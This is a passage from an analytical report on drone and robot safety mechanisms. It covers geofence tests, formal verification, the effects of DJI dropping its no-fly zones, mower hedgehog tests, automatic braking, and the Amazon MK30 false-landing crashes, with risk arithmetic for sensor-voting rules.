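Young, Dill and colleagues reported early flight tests in *SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 paper with the same main title as the design paper. In one series of tests, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle while Safeguard recorded its outputs but did not control the drone. The team found no false alarms and no missed detections.

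In another test, the drone flew above a road at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone over a junction. When the warning came, the autopilot stopped the drone and backed it away, a manoeuvre the team called a "bounce". The drone then tried twice more at lower speeds and got closer each time before the warning, as the formula predicts. On a further flight, the team simulated an autopilot failure by having the autopilot ignore the warning. Safeguard triggered termination before the drone entered the zone. To avoid damaging the drone, the team had set the terminate signal to start an automatic landing instead of cutting the power, so the flight did not test the fall.

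The falls happened later, when NASA was preparing a competition for autonomous drones at a stadium in Hampton, Virginia. The drones were to search a 50-by-50-metre area, and the hard boundary was only about 27 metres from the edge of that area at the closest point. Geuther and colleagues flew drones with Safeguard 48 times, for a total of four hours, and ended two of these flights by cutting the motors.

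The team tested Safeguard in stages. On six flights, a lamp showed when Safeguard would have ended the flight, and on two more, an explosive cutter severed a loose wire. The cutter weighs a few ounces, whereas a relay able to carry the motor current would have been large, heavy and possibly hot. For the last two flights, the team fitted the cutter to the motor cable but left the autopilot powered so that it could record the fall.

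On the first of these flights, a six-rotor Tarot X6 was supposed to complete a search pattern and then fly towards the boundary. When the operator switched to automatic flight, it shot upwards. It then began an emergency landing without holding its position, and the wind carried it towards the western boundary. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was still trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the fence.

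The second drone, a DJI S1000 with eight rotors, flew its search pattern and headed for the boundary as planned. Safeguard terminated the flight, and the drone fell into a net the team had placed where they expected it to land. NASA described it as damaged but potentially repairable.

| At the moment of the power cut | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Speed over the ground | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
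| Estimated wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Distance travelled in the fall | about 18 m | about 15 m |
| Excess over a fall without wind or drag | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

The figure for the Tarot is less certain because the impact cut Safeguard's power before it had saved the data from the end of the flight. The team estimated the landing point from the earlier part of the fall and from photographs.

Both drones travelled farther than the simple formula predicts. The Tarot's settings included an extra acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and no landing buffer, which implies a fall of roughly 14 metres, about 4 metres too short. The drone still landed inside the boundary, presumably because the other allowances in ε made up the difference. Wind is a particular problem on a flight like this one because it can push a drone towards the boundary and also carry it farther in that direction as it falls.

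Geuther and colleagues estimated the effect of wind by dividing each drone's excess distance by the wind speed and adjusting it to a height of 30 metres. The results were 0.59 and 0.54 metres per knot, an average of 0.57. At 15 knots, the competition's limit, wind would add 8.6 metres to the 12.4 metres of the plain fall. The total of 21 metres would be 6 metres less than the 27-metre margin.

That estimate extrapolates from two falls, both in winds of 8 knots or less. A separate simulation gave similar distances, 20 metres for the Tarot and 18 for the S1000. When the team varied the drag and the wind, the longest distance was 22.5 metres. The team therefore recommended a landing buffer of 10 metres and an assumed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At full speed and height, that acceleration adds about 2.7 metres, which brings ε to about 25 metres and leaves only 2 of the 27 metres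 for position error. The organisers later chose a larger site, a speedway where the margin was about 40 metres, but the team did no test flights with its boundary. NASA then postponed the competition.

Position error depended heavily on where the team mounted the antennas. Moving them from a tray beneath the drone to the upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky, cut the errors in position and altitude by "approximately 500% and 200%". An error cannot shrink by more than 100%, so this presumably means that the errors had been several times larger on the lower tray. Moving the antennas could thus matter more than refining the software in any way.

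The campaign showed that the whole chain from position reading to falling drone can work, even during a real autopilot fault. It included far too few flights to show how often the chain fails. Even if Safeguard had made no mistakes on any of the 48 flights, a failure rate of up to 6% per flight would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

### What the proofs cover

A mathematical proof can cover every boundary and position, including the many that flight tests cannot try. The Safeguard team wrote the main functions in the language of the Prototype Verification System (PVS), software in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks every step. Dill and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had proved many of the core sub-functions correct, including one that determines whether a ray from a given point crosses a given edge.

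They did not prove the whole ray-casting method. That would probably require the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop that doesn't cross itself divides a plane into an inside and an outside. The theorem looks obvious but is hard to prove formally.

The proofs also assume exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Moscato and colleagues give an example of a point that lies outside the polygon, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ units from an edge, but is counted as inside when the winding number is calculated with rounding. An error that small hardly matters for a drone whose measured position may be metres out. A more worrying problem is that rounding can also give an edge the wrong contribution to the winding number when the drone is far from that edge. Moscato and colleagues report a conjecture that such errors cancel out over the whole polygon, but they knew of no proof.

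They therefore generated a version of the program that returns a warning whenever rounding might change the result. They proved that every other answer matches the one exact arithmetic would give. The designer still has to decide what the drone should do when it gets a warning.

The team compared Safeguard's own code with its formal specification on 500 polygons, using 200 test points for each. Wherever the code and specification disagreed, the team checked that the point was very close to an edge. These tests are strong evidence that the code matches the specification, but they don't prove it.

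Even an algorithm that has been proved correct can go wrong when somebody turns it into code. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes four bugs in PolyCARP, a NASA polygon library used by ICAROUS, a program that steers drones away from forbidden areas. The team had proved the algorithms correct in PVS and then translated them by hand into programming languages. In one case, a loop stopped before the last edge of the polygon. For a drone about 2 metres from safety, the program suggested a recovery point some 700 metres away. The team found all four bugs by running the specification and the code on the same test cases and comparing the results.

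No proof about polygons covers the data that go into the calculation. The 2016 design paper by Dill and colleagues includes a list of hazards, several of which lie outside the geometry:

| Input or assumption | What can go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite signals are lost or inaccurate | Better receivers, or a second source without GPS |
| Boundary | Survey points are wrong or missing | Aviation standards for collecting and checking data |
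| Fall distance | The drone travels farther than ε | Simulations, larger buffers and a wind limit |
| Power | The battery for Safeguard or the cutter runs out | A battery that lasts three times the expected flight |

The Tarot's fall is an example of the third hazard. Safeguard could classify every point correctly and still cut the motors too late, because its estimate of how far the drone would travel was too low.

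### A separate box or a built-in fence

Most commercial drones with a geofence, including those with DJI's no-fly zones, have it built into the autopilot software. Built-in fences commonly use the same kind of point-in-polygon test as Safeguard. The main difference is that an autopilot failure can also disable a built-in fence, because the fence typically shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system (Dill et al., 2018).

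Keeping the fence separate from the autopilot can prevent many escapes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autopilot loses control and heads for the boundary once in 1,000 flights, and a separate box fails to stop the drone in 1 of every 100 such cases. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a drone escapes once in 100,000 flights. If the fence is built into the autopilot and half of the autopilot's failures disable it too, a drone escapes at least once in 2,000 flights, which is at least 50 times as often.

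The multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. In the 2020 flights, Safeguard had its own receivers, but both of its position sources relied on GPS. Safeguard would end the flight if jamming blocked both sources, but if a false signal shifted both positions by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the error.

Designers of other geofences also have to decide how to handle poor satellite data. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a geofence for an autonomous aircraft that updates its position calculations only when a condition on the GPS data holds. Skipping bad readings can prevent false triggers, but another safeguard has to act if good readings never return.

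A separate box also adds weight. Young and colleagues expected that a rugged version of Safeguard could draw 300 milliamps and weigh 8 ounces (about 227 grams), seven times as much as the whole Crazyflie, before adding a cutter. A drone that small could not carry the box, but its existing processor could run the polygon tests. Dill and colleagues accept building Safeguard's functions into the autopilot if the drone already has a high-grade position sensor, though this gives up some assurance. A built-in fence may be the only practical option on the smallest drones.

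An autopilot with a built-in fence can steer the drone away from the boundary, saving both the drone and its task, whereas Safeguard can only send a signal or end the flight. The two therefore work best together, with the autopilot's fence as the first defence and Safeguard as the last. Later work at Langley let the onboard software do more before ending a flight. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) presented a design for managing risks automatically during a flight. Ancel et al. (2024) report more than 100 flights that tested such functions. At first the software only recorded the manoeuvres it would have used to avoid hazards, and in later flights it commanded the aircraft to carry them out.

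## What does the record in use show about automatic stops and geofences?

Long records of machines working with and without a safeguard can show how often it prevents accidents in ordinary use, which a short series of flight tests cannot. Almost no such records exist for small robots. The closest evidence comes from experiments with robotic lawn mowers and from the period after DJI, the largest drone maker, stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones. Better records exist for fighter aircraft and cars, but these are much less like small robots.

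### Mowers that have to touch an animal to detect it

A robotic lawn mower usually has a bump sensor, which makes it turn away from whatever it hits, and a lift sensor, which stops the blades when something raises its body. Hedgehogs are low, active at night and tend to curl up instead of running away. For *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models of mower into dead hedgehogs to test how well the machines avoid harming them. Every model had to touch a carcass before it reacted, and none detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams. Some models damaged the carcasses extensively, while others left them undamaged.

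A late reflex stop did not always lead to injury. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did less damage in this study. These features are physical, so they can reduce harm even when the sensor misses the animal.

The team tested 19 models on hedgehog carcasses for *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024). A mower detected a carcass without touching it in only one case. Larger carcasses were less likely to be damaged, and height mattered most, presumably because a tall animal pushes against the front of the mower while a low one passes underneath to the blades. This time, the technical features the team examined did not predict the damage, so a buyer can't tell from a list of features whether a mower is safe for hedgehogs. The team designed a standard safety test for individual models, using dummies instead of carcasses.

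These experiments measure what happens once a mower meets a hedgehog, but not how often that happens in gardens, and a live hedgehog might move away. The bump sensors' failures to trigger are still relevant to other cheap robots that use them, because a sensor that responds reliably to a tree or a table leg may not respond to something small, soft and close to the ground, such as a baby's hand.

### Drones before and after DJI's no-fly zones

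DJI introduced geofences in 2013. In the most restricted zones, such as those around airports, a drone would not take off unless its pilot had an unlocking code. In January 2024, the company began replacing its own zone data in Europe with official maps, starting with ten countries including Germany, Switzerland and the UK (DJI, 2024). On 13 January 2025, it turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones", where an app alerts the pilot but does not block the flight. It began extending the change to its remaining markets that November, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

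This is close to a natural experiment, because a fixed limit became a warning while the drones and most of their pilots stayed the same. DJI makes 70% to 80% of the drones operating in the US, according to an article in Commercial UAV News, so the change affected most of the fleet.

The old limit stopped people who did not know the rules, though a determined pilot could remove it. In a Commercial UAV News column, Tom Adams of DroneShield, a company that sells equipment against drones, notes that pilots could unlock a zone in a few extra steps or get around the fence with a hack. But he also recalls "dozens and dozens of times" when his former team detected a drone in restricted airspace whose pilot kept switching it off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off.

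The fence also blocked flights that were allowed. In a post defending the US change, DJI explained that a pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, but still have to wait for DJI to review an unlocking request by hand. Its zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's maps. DroneDJ reports that the waits lasted hours or days and affected emergency services too. The fence causes harm if it delays a search for a missing person, but apparently nobody has measured how often such delays occurred.

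Most outside experts expected the change to make flying less safe. Adams wrote that incidents would "most certainly" increase. Mary-Lou Smulders of Dedrone was most worried about amateurs who don't realise what they are doing. Both of their companies sell drone detection and could benefit from such fears. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who had no such product to sell, said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. DJI replied that similar updates in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures.

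The table gives the main counts from before and after the change. The last full year before the change was 2023 in Germany and the UK, and 2024 in the United States.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sightings near airports, January–March | – | about 327 | 411 | 320 |
| US sightings near airports, April–June | – | – | 617 | 601 |
| German air traffic disruptions, January–June | 72 | 75 | – | – |
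| German air traffic disruptions, January–April | – | – | 47 | 108 |
| German air traffic disruptions, full year | – | 161 | 225 | – |
| UK air ambulance flights disrupted | 8 | 6 | 9 | – |
| US crop-spraying operators reporting an unsafe encounter | 11% | 16% | 20% | – |

### Europe after January 2024

The first European figures fit DJI's statement. Aussiedlerbote's *75 incidents involving drones in the first half of the year* (2024) reports that German air traffic control recorded 75 disruptions by drones in the first half of 2024, compared with 72 a year earlier. Switzerland's aviation office, FOCA, received 68 reports of potential conflicts with drones in 2024, about as many as in each of the two previous years and close to its average of 66 a year for 2017 to 2019.

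However, these counts are too small to rule out a substantial effect. If the German incidents occurred independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the underlying rate runs from a 25% fall to a 44% rise, based on the change from 72 to 75 incidents. DJI also introduced the European update gradually, so some drones probably still had the old zones during those months.

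Drone disruptions in Germany then rose 40%, from 161 in 2024 to 225 in 2025, according to *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026) by DFS, the country's air traffic control company. DFS notes that the federal police began using drone detectors in 2025, which may explain part of the increase. From January to April 2026 there were 108 disruptions, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025, according to osna.fm's *Drone Attacks Double at German Airports, Prompting Call for Stronger Airspace Security*.

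Some of those flights may have been deliberate. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz suggested Russia was behind most of the drone incidents. It also cites media figures showing that drone flights over German military sites rose from 172 in 2022 to 446 in 2023, before DJI changed its geofencing. A saboteur could always have hacked the geofence or bought another make of drone.

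The result can also depend on which incidents an agency counts. Germany's Federal Aviation Office received 118 reports of drone incidents in 2024, according to heise online's *DLR investigates drone incidents at German airports*, and 226 in 2025. The German Aerospace Center analysed the 2025 reports and classed only 116 as relevant, according to Silicon Saxony. Relevant incidents may have increased much less than total reports, which nearly doubled.

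The UK figures are too small to show a trend. DroneXL (2026) reports that drones disrupted a record nine air ambulance flights in 2025, but they disrupted eight in 2023, and chance could easily produce a difference of one or two.

### The United States after January 2025

The FAA received 411 reports of drones near US airports in the first three months of 2025, about 26% more than a year earlier, according to Airspace Watch (2025). This early increase seemed to fit the critics' forecasts.

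Reports fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the level of two years before, although DJI had not restored the no-fly zones. This drop of 91 was larger than the rise of 84 when DJI removed them. The rise in early 2025 could easily have had another cause, because a wave of reports about mysterious drones over New Jersey in late 2024 had led people all over the country to watch the sky.

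There were 601 drone sightings near airports in the second quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than the 617 in the same months of 2025. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports a rise from 320 in the first quarter, but most of that increase is probably seasonal, because sightings go up in warm weather. The last quarter of 2025 had 304 sightings, fewer than the 382 in late 2019, when the geofence was still in place.

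Other US figures were already high, or rising, before the change:

- Drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near misses involving airliners at the 30 busiest US airports in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis that Goytia (2025), in *Drones Cause Two-Thirds of 2024 Near-Misses at US Airports*, describes.
- The share of crop-spraying operators who reported an unsafe encounter with a drone rose by five percentage points in 2024 and four in 2025, as figures in AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* show. Most farmland was probably outside DJI's no-fly zones anyway.
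- The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, against 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year*. But 184 of these were at two fires near Los Angeles that broke out six days before the change. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier yearly average, though the number of fires also varies from year to year.

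### How much can sighting reports reveal?

A reported drone sighting may not have involved a drone. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* says reports come from pilots, the public and police. Magill writes that an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, and investigators found no evidence of an unauthorised flight. Three days later, a pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

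Drones rarely fly that high. Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, used ground sensors in four Indiana cities and Daytona Beach, Florida, to pick up Remote ID, a radio signal in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, only 2.3% went above 1,200 feet. Many of the sightings at several thousand feet may therefore have been birds, balloons or other aircraft. Geofences can't prevent these mistaken reports, so counting them makes any effect of geofences look smaller.

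Pilots also miss most drones. The FAA's database contains five sightings near Daytona Beach for the first nine months of 2024. Between February and August of that year, the sensors detected 335 drone flights in the mapped airspace around the airport. Of these, 161 went above the height the FAA automatically approves at that spot, which is more than 30 for each reported sighting.

DJI's no-fly zones were still in force during these measurements, from November 2023 to November 2024, but they clearly did not keep drones within the FAA's limits. At Terre Haute, 99 of 376 flights went above the mapped height limit. Wallace and colleagues could match only 32% of the flights there, and 53% of those at Daytona Beach, to an automatic approval. These figures don't measure how often DJI's geofence failed, because some of the unmatched flights may have had another kind of permission and its zones did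 not follow the FAA's boundaries.

The same sensors could have provided a much better test if they had kept recording after January 2025, because researchers could have compared the share of flights entering former no-fly zones before and after the change. Drones from Autel and Skydio would have made a useful control group because, according to Smulders, those makers had never imposed such restrictions. The study ended two months too early for this comparison, so Wallace and colleagues could only predict that incursions into airports and other protected areas would probably increase.

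Even that test would miss some of the smallest drones. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* points out that models under 250 grams lost their geofence in the US update and that their pilots can turn off Remote ID.

The US counts make it unlikely that removing the fence caused a large and lasting rise in reported sightings. They can't exclude a moderate rise in actual incursions, and they provide almost no information about collisions because collisions are so rare. The small effect could mean that a clear warning deters most of the people the block used to stop, or that the block never stopped many flights. The available data do not distinguish between these explanations.

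### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 has a clearer record. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began at that moment and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

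Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to a count by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, reported in Defence Blog. The current total is probably higher. These cases are stronger evidence than a change in sightings because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. An aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash.

The designers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Waiting reduces false triggers without causing missed ones, but only if the system can predict the recovery accurately.

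Such timing is harder to achieve on a small drone. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle γ and then pulls up along an arc with acceleration *a*, the height it loses in the arc is

h = (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

The table compares a jet and a small fixed-wing drone, both diving at 30 degrees, with invented but plausible values.

| Aircraft | Speed | Acceleration | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost per second of delay |
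|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 250 m/s | 40 m/s² | 209 m | 125 m |
| Small drone | 15 m/s | 10 m/s² | 3 m | 7.5 m |

An error of 5 metres in the terrain map or the measured altitude hardly matters to the jet, but it is larger than the drone's whole recovery manoeuvre. The drone therefore needs a safety margin that is large compared with that manoeuvre, so it will pull up in many situations where it could have continued safely.

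NASA nevertheless adapted the system for a small fixed-wing drone in the early 2010s, running the software on a smartphone. The test flights showed that the method doesn't need a fighter's computer, but they provided no record of accidents prevented in everyday use. A phone also has far more memory than the Crazyflie.

Auto GCAS also does more than a plain reflex stop. It uses a map and a model of the aircraft's motion, and it responds with a manoeuvre that experts have tested thoroughly. Its success is evidence for automatic intervention in general, but not for the simple thresholds on most small robots.

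### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking in cars has by far the most data. The car brakes if its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a collaboration between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025).

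PARTS (2025) found that cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. So for every 100 crashes that would have happened without the system, 54 still happened with the older models and 48 with the newer ones, about a ninth fewer.

Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect, reducing frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports this as the first statistically significant effect PARTS had found for pedestrian braking. The back of a car is large, has a predictable shape and usually moves in the same direction as the car behind. A pedestrian is smaller and may step out from the side or from behind a parked van.

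The 9% figure is more relevant to a companion robot, which mostly has to avoid people and pets. It does not apply directly, because a slow robot needs far less distance to stop. But a car has better sensors and a faster computer than most small robots, and its driver is usually watching the road. The braking system only has to handle what the driver misses, whereas a robot's reflex stop may be the only protection.

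Cars also brake when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, US regulators opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. A false trigger can cause the type of crash the system is meant to prevent if the driver behind cannot react in time. The PARTS result suggests that the benefits far outweigh this harm overall, at least for front-to-rear crashes. A robot vacuum that stops for no reason risks much less, but a drone that does so in midair may use up the battery it needs to get home.

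### Where there are no figures

No comparable record exists for companion robots. There seem to be no public statistics on how often they injure people, how many hours they operate or how often their stops trigger. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoids, a related type of robot. Most dealt with physical safety, and recent work favoured methods such as collision avoidance and control systems that can cope with faults. Studies like these can show that a method works in a laboratory, but not how many injuries it prevents in people's homes.

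The gap in the record is nearly as wide for everyday drone failsafes. Accident reports describe flights on which a return to launch or an emergency landing went wrong, but pilots usually have no reason to report a failsafe that worked. Accident reports therefore make failsafes look worse than they are, and a maker's list of successful rescues would make them look better than they are. Records on robot vacuums have the same problem, because nobody reports that a vacuum stopped at the top of the stairs.

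Rare injuries also require very large samples. If a stop halves the number of injuries, a study needs enough robots to expect about 47 injuries in the group without the stop and about 23 in an equally large group with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one in 10,000 unprotected robots injures somebody each year, each group needs about 470,000 robots for a year. Car researchers have samples that large, but few companion robots have sold in such quantities, and no maker is likely to disable the stop on half of them. Makers could learn more quickly by logging every time a stop triggers and checking a sample of cases for a hazard. That would show the rate of false triggers within months, although the log would not include hazards that failed to trigger the stop.

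## When does a stop cause the accident it was meant to prevent?

A stop can cause an accident by firing when there is no hazard, or by firing correctly but leaving the robot in a dangerous state. Every drone, for example, has to switch off its motors after touchdown so that the propellers don't injure anyone or tip the drone over. The software detects touchdown from sensor readings, and if these are wrong, it can cut the motors in midair and crash the drone.

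### Motors that stop in midair

Amazon lost two of its MK30 delivery drones on 16 December 2024 when they shut off their own propellers in flight at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes both crashes. The first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and was returning to its landing pad when it cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Without drag, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 kilometres per hour.

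The MK30 estimated its height with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to documents Bloomberg reviewed from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, faulty lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, and a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and did not mention rain, according to the finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as saying there was no rain in the area that day. The disagreement affects the remedy, because a second type of sensor protects against rain, while a software error also calls for better testing. But the accounts agree that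 the altitude reading was wrong and that the update played a part. Two crashes within four minutes also suggest a shared cause rather than a broken part.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had lidar and two metal prongs underneath. These "squat switches" are common in landing gear and close when the ground pushes them in. The MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors while both switches were open. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one of its sources suggested the reason was a change in how Amazon delivers. The MK27 could land in a customer's garden, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

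Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. The company paused deliveries in January 2025 to change the software, but told GeekWire that the crashes were not the main reason. It had also discovered that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved the changes in March, and Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs, so one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident. Amazon's objection is fair because nobody can rerun the flights with a different system, but its own fix also relies on more than one source of data.

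A small processor could also check whether a reading is physically possible. A drone at 66 metres cannot reach the ground in less than 3.7 seconds unless it drives itself downwards, so the software could reject a height that drops to zero faster than that. The check needs only a stored reading and a clock. It would not catch a reading that drifts downwards at a believable rate.

Vibration can also be mistaken for a landing. On 4 June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing a prototype air taxi, with nobody on board, at Manassas, Virginia. The aircraft weighed up to 900 pounds (about 410 kilograms), far more than a small robot, but the same fault could occur in a drone of any size. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the engineers noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, so they ended the test and the pilot ordered an automatic landing. After a short descent,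 the motors went to idle, and the aircraft dropped onto the runway and broke its tail booms.

Aurora's software switched to "ground mode" if either the squat switches closed or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeded a threshold the engineers had based on earlier measurements. During the descent, the airframe began to resonate, and the vibration reached the flight controller and briefly exceeded that threshold. The aircraft had a radar altimeter, but the test configuration did not use it to detect the ground. If the software had also required a radar height near zero, the motors would presumably have kept running.

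### Requiring sensors to agree

Aurora's software accepted either of two signals, while the MK27 needed two out of three. The choice between such rules predictably affects the rates of both false triggers and missed hazards. Suppose that each sensor triggers falsely in 1 of 1,000 flights and misses a real hazard in 1 of 100 cases, and that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

If both sensors must agree, a false trigger requires two errors on the same flight, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. However, the stop misses a hazard whenever either sensor misses it, with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50. If either sensor alone can trigger the stop, false triggers become more likely and missed hazards less likely. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree makes both errors less likely than with a single sensor.

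| Rule | False triggers | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two sensors, either is enough | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | about 1 in 330,000 | about 1 in 3,400 |

These figures are valid only if the sensors' errors are unrelated. Suppose rain causes one in ten of the first sensor's false triggers, and each time it also sets off the second. Rain alone then causes a false trigger in 1 of 10,000 flights even if both sensors must agree, which is a hundred times the rate in the table. Two lidars of the same model would probably share this weakness, whereas rain does not push in a squat switch. A switch has other faults, such as sticking or failing to close on soft grass, but these have little to do with the weather.

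The rate per flight also doesn't show how many chances a stop has to go wrong. Software that checks a sensor 50 times a second makes 30,000 checks in a ten-minute flight. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trigger, and the errors are unrelated, about 3% of flights will have one. A common remedy is to act only after several bad readings in a row. Waiting for five readings delays the stop by up to 0.1 seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels up to half a metre.

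Waiting to see whether Aurora's jerk signal lasted would not have worked well, because a real touchdown also produces only a brief spike. A height reading is more useful here because it stays near zero after landing.

### When is a stop worth having?

Whether a false trigger matters more than a missed one depends on the harm each does. Let *p* be the probability of a real hazard on a flight, *m* the share of hazards the stop misses and *f* the probability of a false trigger on a flight without a hazard. *B* is the harm that a successful stop prevents, after subtracting any harm the stop itself does, and *C* is the average harm from a false trigger. The stop reduces expected harm if

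p(1 − m)B > (1 − p)fC

The left side is the harm prevented and the right side is the harm caused. Because serious hazards are rare, *p* is usually very small, so even a low false-trigger rate can produce more false stops than real ones.

Take a device that cuts a drone's motors if the drone heads out of control towards people. The numbers here are invented. The hazard occurs once in 10,000 flights, a successful stop prevents 90 units of harm, and a false stop causes 10 units on average, since the drone usually falls on empty ground but occasionally hits someone. With the error rates above, the results for 10,000 flights are:

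| Rule | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 89 | 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 88 | 0.1 |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 90 | 200 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 90 | 0.3 |

With one sensor, the device catches 99% of real hazards but makes the drone more dangerous, because it would produce about ten false stops for every real one. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the protection by one unit and removes nearly all of the harm. Even if rain triggers a false alarm in both sensors once in 10,000 flights, the harm rises only to about 10 units, and the device is still well worth having.

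The designer could also keep the same sensor and choose a milder response. If the drone hovered instead of falling, a false stop might cause 0.1 units of harm instead of 10, and false stops from the single sensor would cause only 1 unit of harm in 10,000 flights. But hovering doesn't help if the drone no longer obeys its autopilot. A robot vacuum's cliff reflex passes the test easily because a false trigger does almost no harm when it makes the vacuum back away from a dark rug and miss a patch of dust.

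The test also suggests that the MK30's software should require strong evidence of a landing before it cuts the power. The drone normally lands on Amazon's own pads, where the operator can keep people away, so propellers that spin for a few extra seconds do little harm. A false landing signal at 66 metres destroys the drone and could kill somebody below. Failing to cut the power after a landing mattered more for the MK27, which might have landed near a child or a dog.

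### How hard does a falling drone hit?

The harm from cutting a drone's motors depends largely on the energy of the fall. Without drag, a drone of mass *m* falling from height *h* would hit the ground with energy *mgh*. For a 0.7-kilogram drone at 30 metres, this is 0.7 × 9.8 × 30, or about 206 joules. With drag, it would hit the ground at about 17 metres per second with roughly 105 joules, assuming it presents 0.03 square metres to the air and has a drag coefficient of 1, which are plausible values for its size.

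American and European rules both classify drones by the injury they could cause, but measure it differently. The FAA's rule on flights over people, in force since 2021, sets two injury thresholds for drones above 250 grams. A Category 2 drone must not cause a worse injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. The threshold for Category 3 drones, which face tighter restrictions on where they may fly, is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). The EU's Regulation 2019/945 allows a drone into class C1 if it would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head at terminal velocity, the steady speed at which drag balances weight.

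The next table converts these thresholds into heights. It assumes that the 0.7-kilogram drone meets no drag and transfers all of its energy.

| Threshold | Energy | Height of fall |
|---|---|---|
| US Category 2 | 15 J | 2.2 m |
| US Category 3 | 34 J | 4.9 m |
| EU class C1 | 80 J | 11.7 m |

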